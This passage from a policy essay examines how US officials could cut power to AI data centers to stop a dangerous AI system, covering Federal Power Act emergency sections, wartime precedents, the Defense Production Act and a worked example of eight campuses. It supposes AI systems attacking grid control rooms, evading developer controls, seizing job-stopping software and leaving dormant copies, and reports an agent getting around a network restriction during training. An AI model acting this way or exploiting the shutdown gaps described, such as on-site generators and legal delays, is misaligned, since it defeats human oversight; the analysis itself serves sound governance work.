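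The backup-generator orders avoided this difficulty because Wright ordered generation, which the section expressly allows, and that reduced demand on the grid. The Secretary cannot halt a data center the same way, because that would require ordering the utility to stop delivering power and the data center not to generate its own. Both orders would be the opposite of what the section permits.

The Secretary's power to order "such" delivery as the Secretary thinks best arguably includes the power to decide who receives the electricity. This argument could work in a shortage, when the Secretary might direct scarce electricity to hospitals and away from a data center, but it is far less convincing when the grid has enough for both.

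The Secretary would have a better case if the AI system were attacking power plants or control rooms, because that would put the grid at risk and might well require an immediate federal response. The section would still not list cutting off power among the orders the Secretary can give, although a judge might be reluctant to rule that the Secretary could order every power plant in the region to run but could not order the attacker's electricity cut off. Under the section's wartime clause, the Secretary would not need to prove a shortage but could give only the same kinds of orders.

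An order to disconnect an AI campus from a healthy grid would probably be unlawful. It might still work for a while, because asking the Department of Energy to reconsider an order does not suspend it. Consumers Energy obeyed its orders for more than a year while others contested them, and the owners of the Craig plant obeyed while they sued. If the halt only needed to last a few days, it could be over before a court decided whether the order was lawful.

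The utilities might not comply this time. Consumers Energy could expect to recover its costs from customers, and it joined the case mainly to protect that right. A utility that cut off a data center would instead face a claim from that customer. Given the Michigan ruling, its lawyers might advise it to refuse until a judge had confirmed the order. Meanwhile, the data center could ask a court for an emergency suspension of the order, citing a recent D.C. Circuit decision that appears to settle the main question in the data center's favor.

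### How much control a President should have

The argument over section 202(c) is partly about presidential power, because the Secretary answers to the President. *The President and the Power Grid*, by Alexandra Klass and Dave Owen, argues that control of the grid should stay divided among the states, FERC and the grid operators rather than be concentrated in the presidency.

The Campbell case shows some drawbacks of concentrating authority. A state and a utility spent years planning to replace a plant, and one official reversed the plan a week before it took effect. The court warned that the Department's view would invite "frequent federal interventions" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Investors might hesitate to build new plants if the government could keep old ones running beside them at customers' expense. The court also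 said the Department's view would let the Department choose its preferred power sources in any state.

The Department defends the orders by arguing that the ordinary system is failing. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office in 2025 and later told the Department to speed up its emergency orders. In July 2025 the Department estimated that the country's hours of insufficient supply could rise from about 8 a year to 817 by 2030 if power plants closed as planned, and to about 270 if none closed. It acknowledged that these were not forecasts of blackouts, because grid operators would not let demand grow that far. Wright described the October order as part of using "every available tool to prevent blackouts".

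Critics question how urgent the danger was in the Midwest. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), NERC first rated MISO's long-term risk "high", then found a data error and lowered it to "elevated". NERC rated MISO's risk for summer 2026 as "normal", and the critics argue that the Department's orders did not contribute to the improvement. The Department has a stronger case for its weather orders, because weather emergencies require action across many states within a day. Klass and Owen's objection is also weaker there, since the grid operators asked for help.

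The dispute is harder to resolve when the order would halt an AI system. Stopping a system at several sites would be much easier if one person could give the order. But a President who could cut off electricity to any data center by calling its software dangerous could also use that authority against a company that had criticized the government or competed with a political ally. The threat alone might be enough to pressure an AI company, given what an hour without electricity costs it. The Michigan ruling makes both such a threat and a genuine emergency order less credible.

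Congress could separate the two cases with a law that covered AI emergencies directly. Such a law might require a finding by a named agency, limit the cut to a few days and send any challenge straight to a judge. The proposals before Congress in 2026 had a different aim. The Congressional Research Service describes two bills that would narrow section 202(c) in response to the coal plant orders. One would let the Department delay a plant closure only if the grid operator had asked and nothing else would work. The other would limit emergencies to those that already exist or will occur within six months, and would end every order after 90 days. Both bills will lapse when the new Congress takes over in January 2027 unless someone reintroduces them.

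## Federal powers for war and for attacks on the grid

Section 202(c) gave the federal government only part of its control over electricity in the Second World War. By 1945 a federal board could order any utility, private or public, to disconnect a customer who used electricity for a forbidden purpose. No official clearly has such a power now. The nearest modern equivalents are section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which covers attacks on the grid, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defense. Each could apply to data centers served by different utilities, but only in certain kinds of emergency.

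### Who directed electricity in the Second World War

Planning began almost four years before the United States entered World War II. In March 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt told the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, and the War Department to survey the country's wartime generating capacity. Four months later the two agencies warned of critical shortages. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, the commission then wanted new power plants and new transmission lines between regions, while the War Department wanted coal plants in each industrial center. Roosevelt set up a committee to plan for the shortages, found it unworkable because of infighting, and turned to the commission instead.

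The commission first made heavy use of section 202(c) in June 1941, when defense factories in the Southeast needed more electricity. It declared an emergency there and issued ten orders the same day. One required a new line from a Duke Power substation to an aluminum company's substation. Others bear the names of TVA and an Alabama cooperative, so the commission evidently did not confine the section to private companies. Most of the pre-2000 uses reported by the Congressional Research Service date from World War II. The orders described in the essay increased supply, but when the commission wanted southeastern customers to use less electricity, it issued a "recommendation for curtailment".

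A different body, the War Production Board, imposed compulsory limits on use. Roosevelt created the board in January 1942 to run the industrial war effort. Congress had given the President power to allocate materials and facilities that defense needs had made scarce, and he passed that power to the board.

Utilities began coordinating voluntarily. *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026) describes how 11 southwestern utilities agreed to share power within days of the declarations of war. They needed 120 megawatts for aluminum production in Arkansas, which had only 100 megawatts of capacity. In 1942 a similar pool in the Northwest joined 130 investor-owned power plants and 20 public ones. That May the War Production Board made coordination compulsory. It ordered every utility to run its plants and lines and trade power with other utilities so as to best supply war factories,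 meet essential civilian needs and relieve shortages. Another of its orders, *Utilities Order U-1*, expressly covered government corporations and agencies that supplied electricity.

A binding national rule came about four years after the first survey, but only five months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Planners had spent the 1930s arguing over central control, and the Baker Institute's *Historical Cases for Contemporary Electricity Decisions* notes that the war favored whatever they could adopt most quickly.

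### The lighting ban of 1945

The board was slower to restrict customers. Its Office of War Utilities at first asked businesses to limit their lighting voluntarily. Utah Power & Light passed on one such request in a newspaper notice, *Sign and Show Window Lighting Period is Now From Dusk to 10*.

By January 1945 coal, which fueled about two-thirds of the country's electricity, was in short supply, according to the La Crosse Public Library Archives. On January 15 the board issued Utilities Order U-9, which the Federal Register (1945) printed two days later. The order banned several uses of electricity nationwide, including outdoor advertising, decorative lighting and most shop-window lighting. The ban applied directly to electricity users, including cities and government agencies, which the order defined as "persons".

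Utilities had to help enforce it. A utility that knew of a violation had to warn the customer and, if the customer persisted, report the violation to the board. The board could then order the utility to disconnect that customer and could set the conditions for reconnection. Willful violators also risked a fine or prison.

Of the federal measures from before 2026, this one most resembles a halt. The board could cut off a named customer because of how it used electricity, regardless of who owned the utility. The order also bound the customer, so a modern version that banned the computing itself would still apply to a data center running on standby generators.

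The ban was still a measure against a shortage, and its stated purpose was to save fuel. The board could exempt any area where the ban would save none. The ban took effect 17 days after the board issued it, and customers could appeal on grounds of hardship or public safety. The board lifted it on May 8, 1945. By then it had saved 500,000 tons of coal, a pace that matched the target of two million tons a year, according to a United Press story reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*.

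Roosevelt could also take over an entire utility. On January 12, 1945, he authorized the Secretary of War to seize the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company and operate it as the Secretary thought necessary for the war. His order, in the Federal Register (1945), cited section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, which Congress had extended in 1943 to plants threatened by labor disputes. Once the Army ran a utility, no state commission or company board could have stopped it from opening a particular switch. But Congress designed the seizure power to keep production going, and the power lapsed after the war.

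### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in December 2015. Under it, the President must first give the Secretary of Energy a written determination that a "grid security emergency" exists. The Secretary may then order, without notice or a hearing, whatever emergency measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure.

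The definition of a grid security emergency covers two kinds of event, which may be under way or imminent:

- a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse, or a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance caused by the sun), that disrupts essential control equipment or networks; or
- a direct physical attack on the infrastructure.

In both cases, the event must also significantly harm reliability, or be about to. Critical electric infrastructure means any part of the high-voltage grid whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The section also protects equipment, which can include local wires, that supplies designated defense sites.

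An order can go to NERC, the regional bodies that monitor reliability, or "any owner, user, or operator" of this infrastructure. Section 215A applies in Texas, and it applies to cities and cooperatives despite their general exemption. *Printz* would probably not protect a city-owned utility either. States and private companies both sell electricity, and the Supreme Court said in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that its rule against commanding state officials does not apply when Congress regulates an activity that both carry on.

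Each order lasts at most 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but the President must make a new written determination each time. The Department of Energy adopted its procedures for these orders in January 2018. If time allows, the Secretary consults the affected companies, FERC and others before issuing an order. The Department can require recipients to report what they have done, and a recipient can ask for clarification or reconsideration.

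No President appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so nobody knows how quickly the process would work. Legally, the determination, the order and the power cut could all happen on the same afternoon.

**An AI system that attacks the grid.** Suppose an AI system running at campuses in Virginia, Texas and Tennessee breaks into several grid control rooms and starts opening breakers. Such an attack is close to what Congress had in mind. Lawyers for a data center might argue that software cannot act maliciously, but a judge would be unlikely to accept that while cities were losing power. If a person had directed the system, the argument would not apply.

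The Secretary could order the three utilities to disconnect the campuses under section 215A, which allows any "emergency measures" that protect the grid, whereas section 202(c) lists only ways of supplying power. The Secretary could also try to order the data centers to keep their generators off, on the theory that each is a "user" of the high-voltage grid. NERC's proposal to register large computing sites would support that reading. A small data center on local wires could dispute it more easily than a campus connected to a transmission line.

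Like a grid operator in the same position, the Secretary would still need evidence that the cut would help the grid.

Developers build an AI model by training it on large numbers of chips. A system in training could evade its developer's controls and help someone design a pathogen while the grid has plenty of electricity. The danger could be far worse than a blackout, but there would have been no attack on the infrastructure that section 215A protects.

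If an official argued that an AI system could attack the grid at any moment, the system's ability to break into computers would be weak evidence of imminent danger, since many people and programs have that ability. Records showing that the system had already probed utilities' networks would make the argument much stronger. Courts tend to give a President's findings on national security some latitude, but Congress wrote the definition, and a judge could ask whether the facts fit it.

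The section protects a utility that obeys an order from liability for breaking other parts of the Federal Power Act, and gives it the same protection from environmental penalties as section 202(c). It provides no general protection against a customer's claim for damages. The utility could argue that a valid federal order excused it from supplying the customer, but it could still be liable if a court found the order invalid.

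### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act would give a utility much better protection. Section 707 frees anyone who complies with an order under the act from liability for damages or penalties, even if a court later rules the order invalid. Dominion's lawyers could worry much less about a lawsuit from the data center and would have less reason to wait for a judge.

The act gives the President two main powers over industry. The President can require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities as the President thinks necessary to promote the national defense. Congress took much of the wording of the allocation power from the wartime law that the War Production Board relied on.

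The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly. The term includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so it would cover an attack on the grid and quite possibly a system helping to make a biological weapon. On this point, the second scenario fits more easily under the act than under section 215A.

Whether the government can allocate electricity is a harder question. A 2012 executive order gave the Secretary of Energy the President's powers under the act over "all forms of energy", which it defines to include electricity. But when Congress designated energy a strategic and critical material in 1980, it added that the designation gave the President no new authority for the mandatory allocation of electricity. The government can argue that the original 1950 text already gave it this authority, but the data center can reply that Congress would hardly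 have added that statement if it thought so.

The Department of Energy's regulations support both sides. They let the Department issue a "directive" that forbids a company to use selected materials, services or facilities, and they apply to state and local governments as well as private companies. On paper, the Department could therefore issue directives to both the utility and the data center. But the regulations allow allocation only when supply is too short to meet defense needs through priority contracts, or when using those contracts would severely disrupt the economy. They also rule out rationing "at the retail level", and data centers normally buy their electricity at retail.

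In energy emergencies, too, presidents have used the act to maintain supply rather than halt it. In January 2001, during the California power crisis, Presidents Clinton and Bush relied on it to make gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, which was running out of money to pay them.

The priority power might avoid the electricity problem. The government could place a national defense order for all the computing capacity at a campus, require the company to put that order first, and then leave the chips idle. This would be an odd use of a law meant to increase production, and it would depend on the company's staff to shut down the existing work. But it would not involve the utility, and the generators would not matter.

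The act's main powers, including allocation, may also have expired. They were due to end on September 30, 2025, and Congress appears to have extended them by one year. If so, an order signed in late 2026 would be valid only if Congress had extended them again. Section 707 is permanent, but it protects only companies that obey orders issued under the act. An official would need to check the current expiry date before relying on the act.

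### What a President can do without a statute

A President who could not use these laws might claim authority directly from the Constitution. President Harry Truman did so on April 8, 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the troops. Unlike Roosevelt, who had cited a statute when he seized the Cleveland utility, Truman relied on his general powers as President and commander in chief.

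In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found that neither gave Truman the power he claimed. Being commander in chief did not allow him to seize private companies at home to keep them producing.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since become more influential. He described three situations:

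1. When Congress has authorized an action, the President's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events.
3. When the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had passed laws for such disputes and had declined in 1947 to include a general power of seizure.

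An order to cut power during a real attack on the grid would belong in the first group if the President used section 215A. An order to stop the dangerous training run is harder to place. A data center would argue for the third group, because Congress has defined the emergencies in which federal officials may give orders to the electricity system and has left retail service to the states. The President would argue for the second, because those laws deal with threats to the grid and none addresses a danger from a customer's software.

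The President could also cite Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman but thought a President had some independent power in a grave emergency. Clark thought Truman lost because Congress had already laid down procedures for that kind of crisis. Congress has laid down none for a runaway AI system. The argument is respectable, but a utility's lawyers would take a considerable risk by relying on it, especially without statutory protection like section 707.

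Timing would again favor the government at first. About three weeks after the seizure, a judge ordered the mills returned, but higher courts suspended the order, and the government kept control for almost eight weeks until the Supreme Court ruled. The companies' own managers ran the mills throughout. A power cut would need the same cooperation from utility staff, but for a much shorter time.

### Which powers would reach every utility

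| Power | What must be true first | Utilities it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c), wartime clause | The United States is at war | Private companies; its force against exempt public suppliers is disputed |
| Section 215A | The President finds in writing that a listed threat to the grid is happening or imminent | Every kind that owns, uses or operates critical infrastructure, including in Texas |
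| Defense Production Act allocation | The act is in force, the order promotes national defense and, under current regulations, supply is short or priority contracts would be too disruptive | Every kind, if the act allows the allocation of electricity |
| The President's own constitutional power | A grave emergency for which Congress has provided no procedure | Every kind in theory, with no settled legal basis |

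Section 215A of the Federal Power Act is the only one of these powers that clearly applies across all the jurisdictional boundaries, and it covers only attacks on the grid and a few other physical threats. To cut power to an AI system that has not attacked the grid, a President would have to rely on either a doubtful reading of the Defense Production Act or a constitutional claim like the one Truman made when he seized the steel mills.

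Congress could close the gap by adapting the 1945 lighting ban. A law could forbid specified computing after a named agency found it dangerous, apply directly to data centers, and let the agency order any utility to disconnect a site that did not comply. Congress would have to pass the law before the emergency. According to Emanuel and colleagues, the War Industries Board asked in August 1918 for a bill giving the President central control of the country's electricity systems, but the First World War ended before Congress passed it.

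## A worked example: cutting power to the largest AI campuses

Suppose federal officials want to stop an AI system running at the eight largest AI campuses in the United States. The system has not attacked the grid, so section 215A does not apply, and its operator has not shut it down. The officials need to know who supplies each campus with power and who can give that supplier an order.

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The figures for the eight campuses come from its November 30, 2026 ranking of the five largest sites and from profiles such as *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Google Pryor (North)*. Together, the campuses can use 5,496 megawatts, 35 percent of the total for the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks worldwide. These figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overhead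 raise a site's full demand by 20 to 50 percent.

### Who supplies the eight campuses

| Campus (chip owner; other known or likely users) | Megawatts | Utility and type | Regulator or governing body | Grid operator | Federal emergency powers over the utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2†, Tennessee (SpaceX; Anthropic, Cursor) | 1,246 | TVA*, federal corporation | TVA board | TVA | 215A; 202(c) disputed |
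| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon; Anthropic) | 1,037 | Indiana Michigan Power, investor-owned | Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission | PJM | 215A and 202(c) |
| Stargate Abilene†, Texas (Oracle; OpenAI) | 824 | AEP Texas*, investor-owned | Public Utility Commission of Texas | ERCOT | 215A and 202(c) |
| Prometheus†, Ohio (Meta) | 676 | AEP Ohio, investor-owned | Public Utilities Commission of Ohio | PJM | 215A and 202(c) |
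| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft; OpenAI) | 636 | Georgia Power*, investor-owned | Georgia Public Service Commission | Southern Company | 215A and 202(c) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft; OpenAI) | 369 | We Energies, investor-owned | Public Service Commission of Wisconsin | MISO | 215A and 202(c) |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma (Google) | 368 | Grand River Dam Authority*, state agency | Its own board | SPP | 215A; 202(c) disputed |
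| Colossus 1†, Tennessee (SpaceX; Anthropic) | 340 | MLGW, city-owned | Memphis city council, with TVA for rates | TVA | 215A; 202(c) disputed |

\* Likely supplier, not confirmed. † Has, or is building, large gas-fired plants of its own.

MLGW has described its role at Colossus 1, but the supplier at Colossus 2 is less clear. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists no grid power there, while TVA announced in late November that it had connected the site to its grid. *American Electric Power*, from the industry directory Data Center Observer, lists American Electric Power (AEP), the parent of Indiana Michigan Power, as the supplier at New Carlisle. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* identifies a substation where Meta connects to AEP's network in Ohio. TensorFeed, a website that tracks AI construction, pairs Microsoft's Wisconsin campus with We Energies.

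It can be hard to tell which utility serves a campus. AEP Texas runs the wires in Abilene, but a cooperative serves the surrounding countryside. Georgia lets large new customers choose their supplier, so officials cannot tell from Fairwater Atlanta's address who serves it. The Grand River Dam Authority has supplied Google in Pryor for more than a decade, but it may not supply every building there. Officials who guessed wrong would spend the first hours of the emergency calling a company that cannot cut the power.

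If the table is right, the halt involves eight utilities in seven states. Five state commissions regulate the investor-owned companies, and three public bodies govern the rest. The halt also involves six grid operators, including TVA and Southern Company, which run their own grids.

Ownership is more concentrated than that count suggests. AEP owns the likely suppliers of three campuses with 46 percent of the capacity. TVA sells MLGW the power for Colossus 1 and has the new connection to Colossus 2, though it has not confirmed how much power it supplies there. Those two sites have another 29 percent. The chief executives of AEP and TVA could therefore influence the grid supply to campuses with three-quarters of the capacity, although AEP's three companies answer to three different state commissions.

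The last places on the list are close to arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* puts that site at 333 megawatts, only 7 below Colossus 1. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). It also separately counts three neighboring sites in Sandston, Virginia, with capacities of 238 megawatts (*QTS Richmond 1*), 180 megawatts and 144 megawatts. As a single campus, they would rank sixth and push Colossus 1 off the list. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips there, so officials would not know which AI company to call.

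Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is also missing, because the 1,632 megawatts that Heffernan's article gave as its operating capacity is Epoch AI's projection for 2028.

### Three ways to give the order

Officials could go to each state, send one federal order through the grid operators, or go to the AI developers. The steps and the closest timings from earlier cases are:

| Step | State by state | One federal order | AI developers |
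|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain an order | Same day for a governor's emergency order in Virginia or Texas; up to nine months for new terms from Virginia's commission | Same day in February 2021; one to three days in summer 2026 | No clear power to order a halt; a request needs only a phone call |
| Deliver it | To eight utilities in seven states | To six grid operators, which can call control rooms within minutes | To one company, if officials know whose system it is |
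| Cut the grid supply | Probably minutes once staff accept the order | 55 minutes for 10,745 megawatts in Texas in 2021 | Unnecessary |
| Stop the chips | Needs a separate order about on-site power | Needs a separate order about on-site power | The company's staff stop the work |
| Survive a challenge | Separate lawsuits; a Texas judge can block a cut for up to two weeks | One stay could block the order everywhere | The company can refuse a request |

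**State by state.** Seven governors would each have to find a suitable emergency law, and the laws of Virginia and Texas are only a rough guide to what the others could do. A state generally cannot give orders to a federal corporation such as TVA, so Tennessee's governor could try ordering SpaceX to shut down Colossus 2 instead. But according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company put the site's gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved faster. An order to the turbines' operator might have to come from Mississippi's governor, who would be the eighth involved.

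The Secretary of Energy would sign one order naming the campuses, and the grid operators would pass it to the companies that control the breakers. The February 2021 storm showed that this chain can work in under an hour when everyone accepts the order. Seven of the eight campuses are on the eastern grid, and disconnecting them all at once could remove several times the 1,500 megawatts of demand that data centers dropped in Northern Virginia in July 2024. Grid operators would therefore probably disconnect them in stages, which might add an hour.

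The legal basis for this cut is much weaker than the chain of command, since Section 202(c) probably does not permit it. The quick timings in the table are best cases because they come from orders that utilities had requested.

**The AI developers.** Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, as well as New Carlisle. OpenAI uses Abilene and probably both Fairwater campuses. If the dangerous system belonged to either company, its engineers could stop it at several campuses without involving a utility, and could leave other work running. A power cut at Colossus 2 would stop all work there by Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX, and Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* also lists the Pentagon as a tenant of the cluster.

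OpenAI similarly paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI dated the trigger to September 20, when an agent got around a network restriction during training and the company stopped the affected run. By September 25, it had announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

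That pause was voluntary, so it is weak evidence of how a company that disagreed with the government would act. It also depended on OpenAI's controls still working. The case for cutting power would be strongest if an AI system had taken over the software its developer uses to stop jobs, because engineers would then have to shut down the machines by hand.

### How long the last site takes

Suppose the officials send all eight orders at once, and each utility has a 0.9 chance of complying within a day, whatever the others do. On average, about seven of the eight would comply in that time, but the chance that all eight would is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. For a 0.9 chance of a complete halt within a day, each utility would need about a 0.987 chance of complying.

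A different calculation gives the expected delay. Suppose each utility takes 24 hours on average, the times are independent, and they follow an exponential distribution. That means a utility that has not yet complied is as likely to do so in the next hour as it was in the first. With eight utilities still deciding, the first takes an average of 24/8, or 3 hours. The next takes another 24/7 hours, and so on until only one remains, which takes another 24. The total is:

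24 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 65 hours

The halt is complete only when the slowest utility acts. Sending the orders one after another would take far longer, 192 hours on average.

| Separate decisions | Chance that all comply within a day, at 0.9 each | Expected hours until the last complies, at a mean of 24 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 55 |
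| 8 | 0.43 | 65 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 81 |

The row for five decisions covers the case where AEP decides once for its three companies and TVA decides for both Memphis sites. Going from 8 to 16 authorities adds only 16 hours to the expected delay, so each additional authority adds less delay than the one before.

The two columns use different assumptions. If a utility's compliance time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 hours, its chance of complying within a day is only 0.63. Raising that chance to 0.9 would require a mean of about 10 hours, and the last of eight utilities would then comply after about 28 hours on average. Neither number has been measured in the earlier cases, since no utility has received an order like this one. The calculation shows how delays combine, but it cannot predict how long a real halt would take.

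### When utilities do not decide independently

The independence assumption is probably wrong. If every utility is waiting for the same federal signature, there is one delay instead of eight. If the Secretary has a 0.9 chance of signing within a day and every utility then complies immediately, the chance of a complete halt within a day rises from 0.43 to 0.9. But the chance that no site shuts down that day also rises, from one in 100 million to one in ten.

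Shared legal doubts have the same effect. Lawyers for all eight utilities can read the Michigan ruling on section 202(c), and most would probably reach similar conclusions. If there is an even chance that they all advise waiting for a judge, the chance of a complete halt within a day is at most 0.5, however cooperative the managers are. Better telephones and more practice would not raise that limit.

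A court can add far more delay than a slow utility. If each campus has an independent 0.1 chance of winning a two-week restraining order, of the kind a Texas judge could grant, the chance that at least one campus wins is 0.57. That alone raises the expected time until the last site stops to at least eight days.

Divided control can help the government in this case. A stay of the single federal order could keep all eight campuses running, whereas opponents of separate state orders would need to win in several courts to do the same. If shutting down only some of the campuses would still be worthwhile, officials might prefer to issue both kinds of order.

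### What one holdout leaves running

If one campus held out, the halt would still cover most of the megawatts. Without Colossus 2, the other seven would stop 4,250 megawatts, or 77 percent of the total. Without Colossus 1, the figure would be 94 percent.

Those percentages would matter if the aim were to slow AI research generally, but they are misleading if the aim is to stop one system, which could continue at the remaining site. Even if that site were Colossus 1, the smallest campus on the list, the system would have the equivalent of about 276,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that Epoch AI treats as its unit of computing power. That is nearly as much as the largest AI data center in the world had 17 months earlier, in June 2025 (about 300,000, according to Epoch AI).

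### Whether divided authority is the main obstacle

When Texas utilities cut customers' power to reduce load in 2021, divided control of the switches did little harm because the utilities accepted ERCOT's authority. Even if a single private company supplied all eight AI campuses, its lawyers would ask what law allowed the cut, and the campuses could turn on their generators.

The small number of sites also makes fragmentation a weaker explanation. Eight calls are manageable, and five of them would go to AEP or TVA. Future growth may concentrate capacity further. Epoch AI projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will grow from 369 to 2,263 megawatts by 2028. The same utility would probably serve the larger site, so one company could disconnect more capacity and no other authority would be added.

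But the largest sites hold only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's data note *Largest AI Data Center* estimated that its dataset covered 26 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. The eight campuses now have the equivalent of about 6.2 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million worldwide by the end of 2025, and have sold many more since. If an AI system could run on ordinary cloud servers, officials might have to deal with hundreds of utilities, some of them abroad. Both divided control of electricity and the difficulty of finding the system would then be serious obstacles.

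On-site power is a bigger problem at some of these campuses. Cleanview puts generation at about 1,300 megawatts for Colossus 2 and 198 for Colossus 1, and says Meta's Prometheus campus is due to have two 200-megawatt gas plants. If Meta's plants are finished and overhead adds 20 to 40 percent to each site's computing demand, generation at these three campuses could keep about 1,360 to 1,580 megawatts of computing equipment running, or roughly 25 to 29 percent of the eight-campus total. That excludes Abilene's gas turbines and all diesel generators. Diesel generators typically have fuel for a day or two, but a gas plant can run for as long as its pipeline supplies gas.

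By contrast, Microsoft said in November 2025 that grid power at Fairwater Atlanta was reliable enough to run the chips without on-site generation or battery-backed supplies. A cut by the utility should therefore stop them immediately. One utility might shut down more computing at Atlanta in a minute than TVA could at Colossus 2 in a week.

Deciding to act could take longer than any of this. Officials would have to detect the problem, confirm which system was responsible, and judge whether a cut would help. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification, but he warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. He supports an automatic cutoff when several AI systems accidentally set off a runaway chain of events, because breaking the connection between them may end it. A system that deliberately resists control will adapt to each measure,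 so in that case he wants people to authorize a planned series of escalating steps and keep checking the threat. This procedure is slower, and it applies to the case most likely to call for a halt.

For these eight campuses, the lack of clear legal authority and the on-site generators look like bigger obstacles than the number of utilities. Fragmentation makes both worse, because each additional utility brings another legal department and each additional campus brings another set of generators. However, merging the utilities would not solve either problem.

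The fastest way to stop the work is still for a willing developer to do it. The developer can do this without cutting the power, so there is no need to deal with the utilities, the generators or most of the legal questions. A power cut matters mainly when the developer is unwilling or has lost control of its own machines.

### The case for keeping authority divided

Klass and Owen prefer divided control of the grid because it limits what a President can do alone. A utility's refusal to cut power can ruin a justified shutdown, but it can also limit an abusive one. Suppose a President orders all eight campuses shut down to punish AI companies for criticizing the government. If each utility independently has a 0.3 chance of refusing, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one refuses.

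A false alarm would be expensive too. If computing power at every campus is worth as much per megawatt as Anthropic pays at Colossus 1, shutting down all eight would cost about $27 million an hour, or roughly $660 million a day. A central control that could disconnect every campus would also attract hackers, including any AI system trying to stop its competitors or cause panic. Operators in separate control rooms who check each order are harder to fool all at once.

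Divided authority protects the industry as a whole much better than it protects a company with one large campus. An official who wanted to punish Meta would need only AEP Ohio's cooperation to cut the grid supply to Prometheus. Requiring a judge to approve any cut within a day or two would give such a company more protection without giving every utility a veto in a real emergency.

### What would shorten the delay

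**A law naming one federal authority** would do the most to remove the shared legal doubt, and if it also bound data centers, it would deal with the generators. Gruetzemacher argues that escalating measures against a hostile AI system need to be authorized at the level used for national security, though he does not name the office. The disadvantage of such a law is that it would concentrate power, which Klass and Owen oppose.

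**Standing agreements** with disconnection clauses that also cover on-site generators could work without Congress. Gruetzemacher proposes a related idea, automatic "circuit breakers" like the rules that halt trading on stock exchanges and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. He thinks governments and companies could introduce them now with little political difficulty. Companies whose campuses are waiting for a grid connection would have the strongest reason to sign. Those whose campuses are already running would probably want something in return, such as the cheaper power that Bonneville's smelters received.

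**Filed contact lists** would save officials the hours they might otherwise spend working out who supplies Fairwater Atlanta. Barnett and colleagues want AI chips concentrated in registered data centers, with inspections and records of where the chips are. PJM's new registry and NERC's proposed registration of computing sites would supply part of such a list, but neither would show which AI system runs where. A useful entry would include the developer's emergency contact, the utility's control room, the relevant substations and everyone who operates generators for the site.

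The list would need frequent updates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows its estimate for Abilene rising from 421 to 824 megawatts in two steps between October 28 and November 1, 2026. On November 27 Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, but three days later it raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a list updated once a year would miss much of the capacity it was meant to cover.

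**Drills** would show whether the people on the list can do what officials expect of them. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers rehearse their escalation procedures, and grid operators already practice load shedding. In a joint exercise, a developer could stop its work while the utility prepares to open the right breakers and the operator of the on-site plant prepares to shut it down. The exercise could also test controls at the data center that do not depend on the power supply, such as kill switches for chips. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to these, but they consider controls built into the chips much less mature.

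Practice and better contacts might raise each utility's chance of complying within a day from 0.9 to 0.98. The chance that all eight comply would then rise from 0.43 to 0.85, but only if the utilities had no shared doubt about the law. A drill that ended once the power was cut would also fail to test who may restore it. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before eliminating the threat returns everyone to the original situation, and a resistant system may have left dormant copies on other machines. An agreement or law should therefore specify who can approve reconnection and what that person must check first, because the operator of a campus losing millions of dollars an hour will ask for power back almost immediately.
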